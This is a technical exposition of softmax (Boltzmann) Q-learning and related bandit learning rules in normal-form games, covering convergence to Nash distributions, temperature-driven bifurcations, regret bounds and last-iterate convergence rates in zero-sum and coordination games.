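ε-greedy Q-learners cycle for two reasons. A tiny change in the values can reverse which action a player prefers, and this changes almost its whole strategy. The value of the greedy action also moves many times faster than that of the other action. *Individual Q-learning in normal form games* (Leslie and Collins, 2005) studies a learner that avoids both problems. Its play settles in several classes of games, though on a blurred version of the equilibrium in which every action has positive probability.

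### How the learner chooses and updates

The learner uses softmax choice, also known as Boltzmann exploration. Row plays action i with probability

p_i = exp(Q_i / τ) / Σ_k exp(Q_k / τ)

where Q_i is the value of action i. The temperature τ is a positive number that determines how much the player explores. With two actions, only the difference between the values matters. An action that leads by 1 has a probability of 73% at τ = 1 and 99.995% at τ = 0.1. Multiplying all payoffs by ten has the same effect as dividing τ by ten, so a temperature is high or low only in relation to the payoffs.

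Softmax choice maximizes the average value plus a bonus for randomness, which is τ times the entropy, −Σ p_i ln p_i. Entropy is zero for a player that always takes the same action and highest for one that plays all its actions equally often. This smoothed best reply changes gradually as the values change, whereas an ordinary best reply can jump from one action to another.

After playing action i, the learner updates its value:

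new Q_i = old Q_i + (step / p_i) × (payoff − old Q_i)

The step is the same for all actions and shrinks over time, for example as 1/n in round n. Let M_i be the average payoff of action i against column's current strategy. Row plays action i with probability p_i, so the expected change in Q_i in one round is

p_i × (step / p_i) × (M_i − Q_i) = step × (M_i − Q_i)

The probability cancels, so every value moves towards its target at the same expected rate. This gives the learner the equal relative learning rates of Banchio and Mantegazza using only bandit feedback.

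In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, this rules out cycles. If the values stay bounded, then with probability 1 the noise averages out and defection's lead over cooperation approaches 1, whatever the column player does, as in the smooth model with equal rates. Each player's probability of defecting therefore converges to 1/(1 + exp(−1/τ)). No comparable proof exists for Thompson sampling or for ε-greedy players who average their payoffs.

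But dividing by a small probability can make the step very large. If an action's value trails the best one by 1 at τ = 0.1, its probability is about 1 in 22,000. With a base step of 0.01, a single trial would move its value by 220 times the distance to the payoff. The convergence proofs therefore assume that the values stay bounded. Ozdaglar and colleagues point out that capping the enlarged step at 1 guarantees boundedness, because a value then never moves past the payoff just received.

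The cap stops mattering once the base step is smaller than the lowest probability any action can have. With two actions, payoffs between 0 and 1, and a step of 1/n, this takes at most about 22,000 rounds at τ = 0.1, but it can take 485 million at τ = 0.05.

### Where play settles

If the values stop moving, each Q_i must equal M_i. Each player's strategy is then the softmax reply to the payoffs that the other's strategy produces:

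p_i = exp(M_i / τ) / Σ_k exp(M_k / τ)

A pair of strategies that satisfies this equation for both players is a Nash distribution. Economists usually call it a quantal response equilibrium, following McKelvey and Palfrey (1995). Every game has at least one. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes it as an ordinary equilibrium of a different game whose payoffs include the entropy bonus, and notes that many multi-agent programs keep the temperature fixed and so are learning to play that game.

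Leslie and Collins prove that the players' strategies converge to a Nash distribution with probability 1 in two-player zero-sum games and in two-player partnership games, where both players always receive the same payoff. Both results assume bounded values and step sizes that meet the usual conditions for convergence.

For identical-payoff games, the proof also requires the Nash distributions to be isolated, as Leslie explains in his thesis, *Reinforcement learning in games* (2004). If they formed a continuous line, the players could approach the line and still drift along it. *Regret Minimization in Population Network Games* (2025) makes a similar distinction for large populations of softmax learners on a network. Play converges to a single point in its zero-sum games, but for its potential games, which include identical-payoff games, the theorem guarantees only convergence to a connected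 set.

How far a Nash distribution lies from the exact equilibrium depends on the game as well as the temperature. Consider an uneven version of Matching Pennies, in which column pays row 3 if both show heads, 1 if both show tails, and nothing if the coins differ. In equilibrium, both players show heads a quarter of the time. Solving the equations at two temperatures gives:

| | Exact equilibrium | τ = 0.1 | τ = 1 |
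|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven pennies: row shows heads | 25% | 28% | 51% |
| Uneven pennies: column shows heads | 25% | 23% | 26% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: each player defects | 100% | 99.995% | 73% |

At the equilibrium of uneven pennies, row's two actions have equal payoffs, and a softmax player with tied values shows heads half the time. For row to show heads only 25% of the time, its value for tails must exceed its value for heads by τ × ln 3, which is 1.1 at τ = 1 and 0.11 at τ = 0.1. Column must move away from its equilibrium strategy to create this gap. At low temperatures, the distance from a mixed equilibrium is therefore roughly proportional to τ.

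In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a gap of 1 already separates the values of each player's two actions, and the probability of a mistake falls exponentially in the gap divided by τ. The blur benefits the players, who earn an average of 1.54 each at τ = 1, compared with 1 at the exact equilibrium.

A player at a Nash distribution could gain at most τ times the logarithm of the number of actions by switching to its best action. This is because its smoothed best reply earns at least as much as the best action once the entropy bonus is included, and the bonus cannot exceed that amount. With two actions, the limit is 0.69τ. In uneven pennies at τ = 1, column could gain 0.27 per round by always showing tails, and row could gain 0.02 by always showing heads. At τ = 0.1, neither could gain as much as 0.03.

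### Why the values settle

As with ε-greedy learners, the proof replaces the random updates by a smooth process. Because all values have the same expected speed, one equation covers every action:

dQ_i/dt = M_i − Q_i

It needs no special rule for ties, since the opponent's softmax strategy, and therefore M_i, changes smoothly with the values.

Leslie links this process to one in which the strategies themselves move towards smoothed best replies. If x and y are row's and column's strategies, they change as follows:

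dx/dt = (smoothed best reply to y) − x

dy/dt = (smoothed best reply to x) − y

In a two-player game, an action's expected payoff is an average weighted by the opponent's probabilities, so when the strategies move in this way, the expected payoffs follow exactly the equation for the values. A learner may start with values that no opponent strategy could produce, such as 10 and −5 when all payoffs are between 0 and 1. But this mismatch shrinks exponentially, and Leslie shows that it does not affect where the process ends up.

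The remaining step is to show that the strategy process settles. For this, the proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling until the process comes to rest. In a zero-sum game, a suitable one is the total improvement available to the players:

V = Σ over both players of (payoff plus entropy bonus from the smoothed best reply − payoff plus entropy bonus now)

As the players move towards their smoothed best replies, each changes what the other can earn. In a zero-sum game, these effects cancel when the two players' payoffs are added. The remaining terms give dV/dt ≤ −V, so V falls at least as fast as e^(−t). With steps of 1/n, t grows like ln n, so without noise V would fall at least as fast as 1/n, up to a constant factor.

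Ozdaglar and colleagues trace the version without entropy to Harris (1998). Faizal, Ozdaglar and Wainwright (2024), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Best-Response Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Matrix Games*, show that V is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far each strategy is from its smoothed best reply. They also show that V has a single minimum in a zero-sum game, so there is only one Nash distribution at each temperature.

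In an identical-payoff game, the common payoff plus both players' entropy bonuses rises whenever either player moves towards its smoothed best reply, and stops rising only at a Nash distribution. The game may have several Nash distributions, so the starting values and chance can affect which one the players reach.

Neither function works in general. Leslie simulates individual Q-learning at τ = 0.1 in Shapley's game, which has three actions per player and in which fictitious play also fails to converge. The strategies keep cycling, but they converge if one player uses steps of (n + 100)^(−0.9) and the other uses larger steps of (n + 100)^(−0.7). The player with the larger steps then stays close to its smoothed best reply while the other adjusts more slowly, which breaks the symmetry behind the cycle.

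A higher temperature is another remedy. *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (2024) cites a proof by Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras that, in every finite game, the smooth version of softmax Q-learning converges to a single point if the temperature is high enough, although that point is then a heavily blurred equilibrium.

### No cycles with two actions each

In two-by-two games, any positive temperature is enough. Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, analyze the continuous-time process and allow the players to have different temperatures. Let x and y now be the probabilities with which row and column play action 1, and let u = ln(x/(1 − x)) and v = ln(y/(1 − y)) be the corresponding log-odds. Under softmax choice, a player's log-odds equal the lead of action 1 divided by its temperature, so the process becomes

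du/dt = G(y)/τ_row − u

dv/dt = H(x)/τ_col − v

Here G(y) is how much more row earns on average from action 1 than from action 2 when column plays action 1 with probability y, and H(x) is the same for column.

The players cannot follow a closed cycle. Such a cycle would be a loop in the plane with coordinates u and v, and because paths cannot cross, every point inside the loop would stay inside and the enclosed area would remain constant. But the terms −u and −v shrink every area at a constant rate, while G(y) and H(x) only shear it, because each depends only on the other player's coordinate. Without a closed cycle, a bounded path of this kind in a plane must approach a rest point. With three actions per player, the process has four dimensions, and the argument no longer works.

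At zero temperature, players of Matching Pennies would circle the equilibrium forever in this model. At a positive temperature τ they spiral inwards, but slowly when τ is low. Near the equilibrium, each cycle reduces their distance from it by about 72% at τ = 0.1 but only 12% at τ = 0.01. Tuyls, Hoen and Vanschoenwinkel reported cycles among softmax learners in 2006, but Kianercy and Galstyan believe those learners were converging slowly.

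The process converges in all six game classes that Wunder and colleagues defined, including Spoiled Child, where ε-greedy play never settles. Kianercy and Galstyan contrast their result for the Prisoner's Dilemma with the endless switching of ε-greedy players, which they attribute to abrupt changes between greedy actions.

This comparison changes two things at once, because their model also assumes that both of a player's values adjust at the same speed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, equal speeds alone would make an ε-greedy player permanently prefer defection. A softmax learner that does not divide its steps by p_i does not adjust its values at equal speeds. Its behavior depends on each value, not just on their difference, so the process has four dimensions even when each player has only two actions, and the area argument does not apply.

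### Jumps at critical temperatures

The number of rest points depends on the game and the temperature. Kianercy and Galstyan find that when both players have the same temperature, a game with one equilibrium has one rest point, which attracts play from every start. A game with two pure equilibria and a mixed one has three rest points at low temperatures and one at high temperatures. When there are three, the middle one is unstable, and the starting values determine which of the other two the players reach.

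One of their examples is a stag hunt. Two hunters get 6 each if both hunt the stag and 2 each if both hunt hares. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets nothing and the other gets 3. Both pure equilibria are strict. If both hunters have temperature τ and hunt the stag with probability x, the rest points satisfy

(5x − 2)/τ = ln(x/(1 − x))

Suppose the hunters have settled on hares and the temperature slowly rises. At τ = 0.72, they still choose hares 85% of the time. At about 0.725, the hare rest point merges with the unstable one and both disappear. By τ = 0.73, only one rest point remains, where they hunt the stag 98% of the time. Lowering the temperature again does not take them back to hares, because the stag rest point remains stable.

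The change is gradual in games where neither pure equilibrium has such an advantage. If both players earn 1 for choosing the same action and nothing otherwise, they match on one of the two actions at low temperatures. At τ = 0.4, each still plays that action 86% of the time. The share falls to 50% as τ rises to 0.5, and above 0.5 both players choose at random.

### Rest points that match no equilibrium

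Players with different temperatures can also have several rest points in a game with only one equilibrium. The following payoffs, with row's first, produce one of the cases Kianercy and Galstyan describe:

| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays 1 | 11, 2 | 1, 0 |
| Row plays 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 8 |

Row's action 1 is dominant, and column's best reply to it is action 1, so (1,1) is the only equilibrium. Suppose row has a temperature of 2 and column a temperature of 0.1. If column plays action 2, row earns only 1 more from action 1 than from action 2, and chooses action 1 in 62% of rounds. Against this mix, column earns an average of 3.0 from action 2 and 1.2 from action 1, so it almost always plays action 2. Both strategies then stay the same. Row earns about 0.6 per round at this rest point, compared with 11 at the equilibrium.

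A second stable rest point lies close to (1,1), where row's lead is 11 and row hardly ever plays action 2. The players' starting values determine which of the two they reach. If column is nearly greedy, it prefers action 2 whenever row plays action 1 less than 80% of the time, so the bad rest point exists at every row temperature above about 0.72. Above about 7.9, row explores so much that the good rest point disappears. If both players had a temperature of 2, the bad rest point would disappear instead, and they would settle where row plays action 1 in 98% of rounds and column plays it in 71%.

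Thompson samplers always converge to (1,1) in this game, because row tries action 2 less and less often. Softmax players with fixed temperatures never stop exploring, and one player's exploration can change the other's best reply.

### How many rounds it takes

The theorem of Leslie and Collins gives no rate of convergence. Later work on zero-sum games measures progress by the Nash gap, the sum of what the two players could gain by switching to their best replies. The results below assume payoffs between −1 and 1.

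Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, smooth the learning in a second way. Each player stores a strategy as well as values and in each round moves the strategy a small step towards the softmax reply. The values therefore have time to adjust before the opponent's behavior changes much, and the players do not divide their steps by p_i. With steps proportional to 1/k in round k, the expected Nash gap after K rounds is at most

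(a term proportional to 1/K) + 2τ ln A

where A is the larger number of actions available to either player. The second term is the permanent cost of softmax choice. *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2024) explains that the gap generally cannot vanish at a fixed temperature, because an equilibrium may leave some actions out entirely while softmax always gives them some probability.

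The 1/K rate holds only for a fixed temperature. To bring the second term below 0.1 with two actions, the players need a temperature of about 0.07. At that temperature, a player chooses an action whose value trails the other's by 2, the largest possible difference, with a probability of about one in a trillion, so the player has almost no chance to correct a value that is wrongly low. Faizal and colleagues point out that the number of rounds this analysis requires for a total gap of ε grows exponentially in 1/ε.

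They remove the exponential growth by combining slow strategy updates with the division by p_i. They set the temperature τ in proportion to the target ε and start both players with equal probability on every action. They track how quickly the probabilities of poor actions can fall, instead of assuming the lowest probability softmax allows. They also use a Lyapunov function whose curvature grows only in proportion to 1/τ.

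With these changes, the required number of rounds grows at most like (1/ε)^(8+ν) for any positive ν, though the constants increase as ν gets smaller. Halving the target gap ε still multiplies the bound by at least 256. For players who know the payoffs and see each other's strategies, the bound grows like 1/ε², so halving the gap multiplies it by about four. These are upper bounds, so actual play may converge much faster.

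Other methods do better with the same information. According to *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (2026), Cai and colleagues first achieved a rate of t^(−1/6) in expectation and t^(−1/8) with high probability in 2023. *The Harder Path* (2026) studies how fast such learning can be if the players do not coordinate. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games...* (2026) reports that the best possible rates for bandit feedback are t^(−1/3) in expectation and t^(−1/4) with high probability. Averages of past play can converge faster, at t^(−1/2).

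These limits concern convergence to the exact equilibrium, so they are consistent with the 1/K rate of Chen, Zhang and colleagues, which holds only up to the permanent softmax term.

The log-barrier method replaces the entropy bonus with τ times the sum of the logarithms of the action probabilities, which penalizes small probabilities much more heavily. If τ = 0.05 and one of two actions has a value 1 lower than the other, softmax plays the worse action about once in 500 million rounds. A player maximizing its average value plus the log-barrier bonus would play it about once in 21. This player explores far more at the same temperature, so its estimates of poor actions stay more accurate.

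None of these faster methods is ordinary softmax learning. For softmax learners, *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) still cites the work by Faizal and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues. It also cites a rate of t^(−1/2) for players who can see each other's actions.

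## Zero-sum games: payoff gaps speed up learning, and mixed equilibria remove them

In Matching Pennies, softmax players can settle at the equilibrium because they play tied actions equally often. A player that becomes greedy as its evidence grows cannot settle there. If column shows heads with probability y, row earns y on average from heads and 1 − y from tails, so heads leads by 2y − 1. At the equilibrium, y is one half, so the actions have equal value and more data will not reveal a gap between them. Near a strict pure equilibrium, by contrast, a player's estimated values differ by its own-action gap once it has enough data.

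### A tie that more data cannot break

Suppose column mixes evenly and row has shown each side of the coin 5,000 times. Row's payoffs are 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its average payoffs for the two sides typically differ by about 0.01 through chance. A greedy row player always shows the side with the higher average, so column could win every round by predicting it. After 20,000 plays of each side, the typical difference falls to 0.005, but a greedy player is just as predictable.

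Thompson sampling does not make row's probability of showing heads settle near one half. Suppose heads and tails each give row an average payoff of 0.5 with a variance of 1. After 5,000 plays of each side, the difference between their observed averages has a standard deviation of 0.02, and Thompson sampling's random draws add noise with the same standard deviation to that difference. Row's probability of showing heads is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Both standard deviations shrink at the same rate with more plays, so further play does not narrow this range. ε-greedy Q-learners approximate the even mix only by switching greedy actions back and forth. The payoff-gap condition excludes such games because it requires both players to have a dominant action.

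### Regret, the duality gap and importance weighting

Other learning rules aim for low regret, and they come with guarantees for mixed equilibria too. Let column's payoff be the negative of row's, which holds in Matching Pennies once we subtract one half from every payoff. If x_t and y_t are the players' strategies in round t, row's regret after T rounds is

max over actions i of Σ_t (payoff of i against y_t − payoff of x_t against y_t)

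Column's regret has the same form. The duality gap, another name for the Nash gap, instead applies to a single pair of strategies and adds up what each player could gain by switching to its best reply. In Matching Pennies, if the players show heads with probabilities x and y, it equals

|x − 1/2| + |y − 1/2|

It is 0 at the equilibrium and 1 when both players always show one side.

In a zero-sum game, the duality gap of the two players' average strategies equals the sum of their regrets divided by T, the number of rounds. This is because their actual payoffs cancel in the sum, and the best single action against everything the opponent did is also the best reply to the opponent's average strategy. So if both regrets grow more slowly than T, the average strategies approach an equilibrium.

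To keep its regret low, a player needs to know what each action would have earned in every round. Importance weighting estimates this from the player's own payoffs. In each round, the estimate for action i is

payoff / x_t(i) if the player played i, and 0 otherwise

The player plays i with probability x_t(i), so the average estimate equals the true average payoff of i against the opponent's current strategy.

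The importance-weighted estimate removes the error from uneven sampling because it covers every round, whereas an empirical mean covers only the rounds in which the player chose the action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma example where both players drifted from mostly cooperating to mostly defecting, the empirical means were 2.46 for cooperation and 1.54 for defection. With importance weighting, a rare cooperative round in the second half counts nine times as much as a common one in the first half. The expected estimates are 1.5 for cooperation and 2.5 for defection, which matches defection's true advantage of 1.

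The drawback is that these estimates are noisy. If a player chooses an action with probability 0.001, the action's estimated payoff is zero in about 999 of every 1,000 rounds, and a thousand times the observed payoff when the player does choose it. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* notes that the variance grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Empirical means don't have this problem because they improve with every play of the action.

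### How payoff gaps reduce regret

Ito, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback*, study what happens when both players use Tsallis-INF. Zimmert and Seldin developed this rule for a single player choosing among slot machines. Let S_i be the sum of the importance-weighted estimates for action i so far. In round t, the player chooses the strategy x that maximizes

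Σ_i x(i) S_i + 4√t Σ_i √x(i)

The second term is a bonus for spreading probability over several actions. The solution gives action i the probability

x(i) = 4t / (λ − S_i)²

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

If the best action leads another by an average of Δ per round, then, ignoring noise, the player chooses the worse action with a probability of about 4t/(Δt + 2√t)² in round t. For Δ = 0.3, that is 1 in 256 in round 10,000 and 1 in 23,000 in round 1,000,000. In the long run the probability is close to 4/(Δ²t), so after T rounds the player has made about (4/Δ²) ln T such choices. Each loses an average payoff of Δ, for a total loss of about (4/Δ) ln T. A smaller gap therefore increases the total loss, because the number of mistakes grows faster than the loss from each one shrinks.

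Ito and colleagues prove a bound of this form for games with exactly one equilibrium in pure strategies. Each player's regret is at most a constant times

(Σ_i 1/Δ(i) + Σ_j 1/Δ′(j)) × log T

Δ(i) is what the row player loses by switching from its equilibrium action to action i while the column player keeps its equilibrium action, and Δ′(j) is the column player's corresponding loss from switching to action j. In a two-by-two game, these are the two own-action gaps.

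The proof combines two facts about R, the sum of the players' regrets when measured against their equilibrium actions. Because the game is zero-sum, R equals the total probability that the players have put on other actions, with each action weighted by its gap. The rule also guarantees, against any opponent, that R is at most a constant C times the sum of √(x_t(i)/t) over all rounds and all non-equilibrium actions of both players. For any positive gap,

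C√(x/t) ≤ Δx/2 + C²/(2Δt)

Summing the first term on the right over all actions and rounds gives R/2. Subtracting this from both sides and doubling gives R ≤ C² × (sum of 1/Δ) × (1 + ln T).

This bound does not depend on the payoffs outside the equilibrium's row and column, so a player can have low regret even if the opponent's choice affects its payoffs much more than its own choice does. The argument uses the zero-sum property to cancel the players' payoffs, so it does not extend to the Prisoner's Dilemma.

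Ito and colleagues also show that no rule with reasonably low regret in every game can improve on this dependence on the gaps by more than a constant factor, even if one program controls both players. The gaps also determine how soon an observer can identify the equilibrium. In a two-by-two game where both gaps are Δ, after a number of rounds proportional to 1/Δ², each player's most frequent action is its equilibrium action with probability at least 3/4.

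If the only equilibrium is mixed, the inequality fails for the actions in the mix, because their gaps are zero. The best that remains is a bound proportional to √T. For a game in which row mixes k actions at equilibrium and column mixes l, Ito and colleagues prove a regret bound of order

√((k + l − 2)T)

plus a logarithmic term for the actions outside the mix, which do have positive gaps. In Matching Pennies, k and l are both 2. In a game with 100 actions per player and an equilibrium that mixes only two of them, the √T term is the same as in Matching Pennies, and the other 98 actions add only a logarithmic cost.

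The change from pure to mixed equilibria can be gradual. In one example, the row player plays its second action with probability 3ε at equilibrium, and the column player plays its first with probability ε. For ε = T^(−1/3), the regret grows only like T^(1/3), and simulations with 512 runs per setting closely matched that rate.

### Why averages can hide cycling

Both players can have low regret while playing far from equilibrium in every round. Suppose the players of Matching Pennies cycle through the four combinations of coins. Row wins half the time and would also have won half the time by always showing heads or always showing tails, so its regret is zero after each full cycle, and so is column's. Yet the duality gap is 1 in every round. If regret compared each round with the best reply in that round instead of with one fixed action, the players' combined regret would be T after T rounds.

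Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* that many standard low-regret rules fail to settle in zero-sum games, where play can cycle or become chaotic. Tsallis-INF belongs to one of the families they name. Ito and colleagues prove that its strategies settle when the game has a single pure equilibrium: the expected square root of the duality gap falls like 1/√t, up to logarithmic factors. They have no such result for mixed equilibria, and one would be hard to get because chance alone can push play away from a mixed equilibrium. If both players of Matching Pennies had mixed evenly for t rounds, row's estimated total payoffs for heads and tails would typically differ by about 2.8√t, on a payoff scale from −1 to 1. Row would then play the leading side 84% of the time instead of the equilibrium's 50%, whether t is a thousand or a billion.

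One remedy, from Cai and colleagues, is for each player to run a low-regret rule in the background and play the average of the strategies it has produced so far. The rule requires each action's payoff against the opponent's background strategy, which the opponent never plays. The player can calculate this because the payoff against an average of strategies is the average of the payoffs against each one. In round t, it multiplies each action's current payoff by t and subtracts t − 1 times that action's previous payoff.

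With exact payoffs, this makes the duality gap of the actual strategies fall like 1/t. With noisy payoffs, the multiplication also magnifies the errors, so an error of 0.01 in round 1,000 becomes 10. Players who see only their own payoffs must therefore spend many rounds on each estimate, and the guaranteed rate slows to t^(−1/5).

### Why separate learners settle slowly

Better methods cannot improve the t^(−1/5) rate all the way to the t^(−1/2) that averages achieve. In *The Harder Path*, Fiegel and colleagues prove that when players never see each other's actions, the duality gap of their current strategies cannot in general shrink faster than t^(−1/4).

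The proof uses a variant of Matching Pennies. The table gives the probability that row loses the round:

| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays 1 | 2/3 − ε | 1/3 + ε |
| Row plays 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The number ε is small, and row does not know its sign. Column's equilibrium strategy is an even mix either way, but row's is to play action 1 with probability 59% if ε is 0.05 and 43% if ε is −0.05.

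Row can learn ε only while column deviates from its equilibrium strategy. If column plays action 1 with probability 1/2 + δ, row loses with probability 1/2 + δ/3 − 2δε when it plays action 1 and 1/2 − δ/3 when it plays action 2. Column's equilibrium strategy, δ = 0, is optimal because it makes row lose half the time whichever action row plays. This is true for every ε, so row's losses then give it no information about ε.

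For small δ, row still learns something, but very slowly. The two possible values of ε change row's chance of losing with action 1 by 0.2δ:

| Column's deviation δ | Difference in row's chance of losing | Plays of action 1 needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | about 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | about 2,500 |
| 0.01 | 0.002 | about 250,000 |

Suppose the players' duality gap falls like t^(−a). Column's deviation δ must then fall at least that fast, because it contributes to the gap. In each round, row gains information about ε proportional to (δε)², so the total after T rounds is at most about ε²T^(1−2a). Row can tell ε from −ε only if this total reaches some constant level, which requires ε to be at least about T^(−(1/2−a)). If ε is smaller, row may well choose a strategy that suits the wrong game, and this error alone creates a duality gap of at least ε/2. The gap therefore cannot fall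 faster than T^(−(1/2−a)), so a ≤ 1/2 − a, which means a is at most 1/4.

When only the averages have to converge, the column player can keep deviating widely in both directions. The row player's information then grows in proportion to T, which allows the usual convergence rate of t^(−1/2).

The limit is t^(−1/4) for a high-probability guarantee and t^(−1/3) for the expected gap. Row learns more when column makes large deviations in a small share of rounds than when it makes small deviations in every round, for the same expected gap. If column deviates in a t^(−1/3) share of rounds, the expected gap from these deviations and row's remaining error shrink at the same rate.

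Fiegel and colleagues turn this idea into a method whose expected gap falls like t^(−1/3), up to logarithmic factors. In exploratory rounds, both players run a low-regret rule based on importance-weighted estimates. In all other rounds, they play that rule's average strategies. For the best expected gap, the players explore in about one round in 100 by the millionth round. They must explore in the same rounds, so they share a random number at the start. Each player still draws its own action separately, so sharing the timing does not correlate their actions.

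Another of their methods needs no shared number but requires the players to know in advance how many rounds they will play, and its best guarantee holds only near the end. Cai and colleagues explain that such guarantees are weak because a player could meet one by running any low-regret rule until the second-to-last round and then playing its average strategy once.

The log-barrier method that Fiegel and colleagues published in 2026 removes both restrictions. It reaches t^(−1/4) with high probability in every round, again up to logarithmic factors. Its advantage is its mild response to the extreme estimates that importance weighting produces. Suppose a player with a step size of 0.01 tries an action that it plays with probability 0.001 and incurs a loss of 1. The estimated loss is 1,000. The usual entropy-based update then cuts the action's probability by a factor of about 22,000, so the player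 may not try it again for millions of rounds. The log-barrier update cuts it by about 1%.

### What seeing the opponent's actions changes

In the game from the proof, row could learn ε without any help from column if it saw column's actions. It would keep separate averages for rounds in which column played 1 and rounds in which column played 2, and these would approach 2/3 − ε and 1/3 + ε even if column mixed evenly. Hait and colleagues (2026) prove that this information brings the current strategies back to the rate of the averages:

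| What converges | What each player sees | Best rate | Rounds needed to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average strategies | Own payoffs | t^(−1/2) | 4 times as many |
| Current strategies, expected gap | Own payoffs | t^(−1/3) | 8 times as many |
| Current strategies, with high probability | Own payoffs | t^(−1/4) | 16 times as many |
| Current strategies, with high probability | Own payoffs and opponent's actions | t^(−1/2) | 4 times as many |

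*Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* achieves a gap of order √(d/t) when each player has d actions, the best possible up to logarithmic factors. A competing seller's price is usually public, so the limits for players who see only their own payoffs may reflect how firms program their software more than what firms could know.

Seeing the opponent's actions also helps against an opponent who follows no particular learning rule. Zhang (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback*, measures how far a player's total payoff falls short of what an equilibrium strategy would guarantee. A player who sees the opponent's actions can keep this shortfall to order (log T)² in every finite zero-sum game. Without seeing them, the shortfall must grow like √T in some two-by-two games. Zhang also cites a logarithmic bound for players who see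 only their own payoffs, but it requires a strict pure equilibrium, where positive payoff gaps can partly make up for not seeing the opponent.

### Sampling whole payoff matrices

A program that controls both players can keep a separate average for each pair of actions. Every pair has a fixed average payoff, so uneven sampling does not distort these estimates. *Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (Yılmaz and Dimitrakakis, 2025) uses such averages to rule out pairs that are probably not an equilibrium. Its regret bound is of order log(TΔ²)/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap. The analysis covers only pure equilibria, where positive gaps let the program permanently discard the other pairs.

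The Thompson sampling method of Abe and colleagues also covers mixed equilibria. It first plays every pair of actions once. In each later round, it draws a random value for every entry of the payoff table, based on the entry's average and number of observations so far. It then calculates an equilibrium of the sampled table, draws each player's action independently from that equilibrium, and updates the entry for the pair it played.

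Abe and colleagues add up the duality gap over all rounds. For games with a single equilibrium, they prove that the expected total is at most

C_mix √T + C_out log T + a constant

C_mix is zero if the equilibrium is pure, so the total then grows only logarithmically. C_out is zero if both players mix over all their actions.

The difference comes from how small errors in the table affect an equilibrium. If every payoff difference that supports a pure equilibrium is at least 0.3, an error of 0.1 in each entry leaves the equilibrium unchanged. In Matching Pennies, an error of 0.1 in the row player's payoff for two heads moves both players' probability of heads from 50% to 47.6%, which creates a duality gap of 0.048. An error of 0.01 still creates a gap of 0.005. Errors shrink like 1/√t as data accumulate, and the sum of 1/√t over T rounds grows like 2√T.

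For mixed equilibria, Abe and colleagues also calculate the exact coefficient of √T. In Matching Pennies, with a payoff noise standard deviation of 1, it is about 4.5, so the total gap is about 450 after 10,000 rounds and 4,500 after a million. By comparison, in a two-by-two game where each player's action adds a fixed amount to the payoff and each player loses 0.3 by leaving the equilibrium action, their lower bound for efficient methods is about 13 ln T in the long run, or 184 after a million rounds.

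The tie still slows learning under joint control. Abe and colleagues prove that for some games with a fully mixed equilibrium, no method can avoid a total gap of order √T. But joint control does keep the total gap smaller. For separate players in the worst case, the expected gap falls only like t^(−1/3), so the total grows like T^(2/3).

It also protects the program from an opponent who withholds information. Playing an estimated equilibrium does not always produce the observations needed to correct the estimate, as the game from Fiegel and colleagues' proof illustrates for separate players. Abe and colleagues show that the random draws are close enough to the true table often enough for the players to keep observing all the relevant entries, but only if both players follow the same draw. They cite a 2021 result by O'Donoghue and colleagues that a single player who samples whole matrices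 can lose a fixed amount per round forever if the opponent's play prevents that player from learning the payoffs it needs.

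## Coordination games: which of several pure equilibria is reached

A game can have several strict pure equilibria, each with positive own-action gaps that hold two learners in place. Proving that play converges to an equilibrium then leaves open which one the players reach. Consider the following game, where k is a penalty of zero or more:

| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays 1 | 10, 10 | −k, 0 |
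| Row plays 2 | 0, −k | 6, 6 |

Both (1,1) and (2,2) are strict equilibria, and both players prefer (1,1). A player who chooses action 1 alone pays the penalty.

Suppose both players assign action 2 the highest value. They play (2,2) in nearly every round, and the value of action 2 approaches 6. When row tries action 1, column is almost certainly playing action 2, so row receives −k and its ranking stays the same. Similarly, when the players have settled on (1,1), a player who tries action 2 receives an equally poor payoff.

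Action 1 has the higher average payoff only if the opponent plays it in more than (6 + k)/(16 + k) of rounds, which is 37.5% without a penalty (k = 0). An ε-greedy opponent who prefers action 2 plays action 1 with probability ε/2, so even without a penalty, ε would have to exceed 0.75 for action 1 to have the higher average payoff at the poor equilibrium. When k is 4 or more, no exploration rate is high enough.

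### How a few early payoffs decide

Suppose both players choose at random for four rounds and then play the action with the higher average. Without a penalty or noise, a single choice can decide where they end up:

| | First history | Second history |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs played | (1,2), (2,2), (1,1), (2,1) | (1,2), (2,2), (1,2), (2,1) |
| Row's values of actions 1 and 2 | 5, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Column's values of actions 1 and 2 | 5, 3 | 0, 2 |
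| Play from round 5 | (1,1) | (2,2) |

The histories differ only in the column player's choice in round 3. After the second history, both players' values for action 2 rise towards 6, while their values for action 1 stay at 0.

With a penalty of 10, the first history also leads to (2,2), because each player has received −10 and 10 from action 1, an average of 0, compared with 3 from action 2. Luck would matter less if the players explored at random for much longer. For a penalty of k, action 1 would then average (10 − k)/2 and action 2 would average 3, so the players would reach the good equilibrium if k is below 4 and the poor one if it is above.

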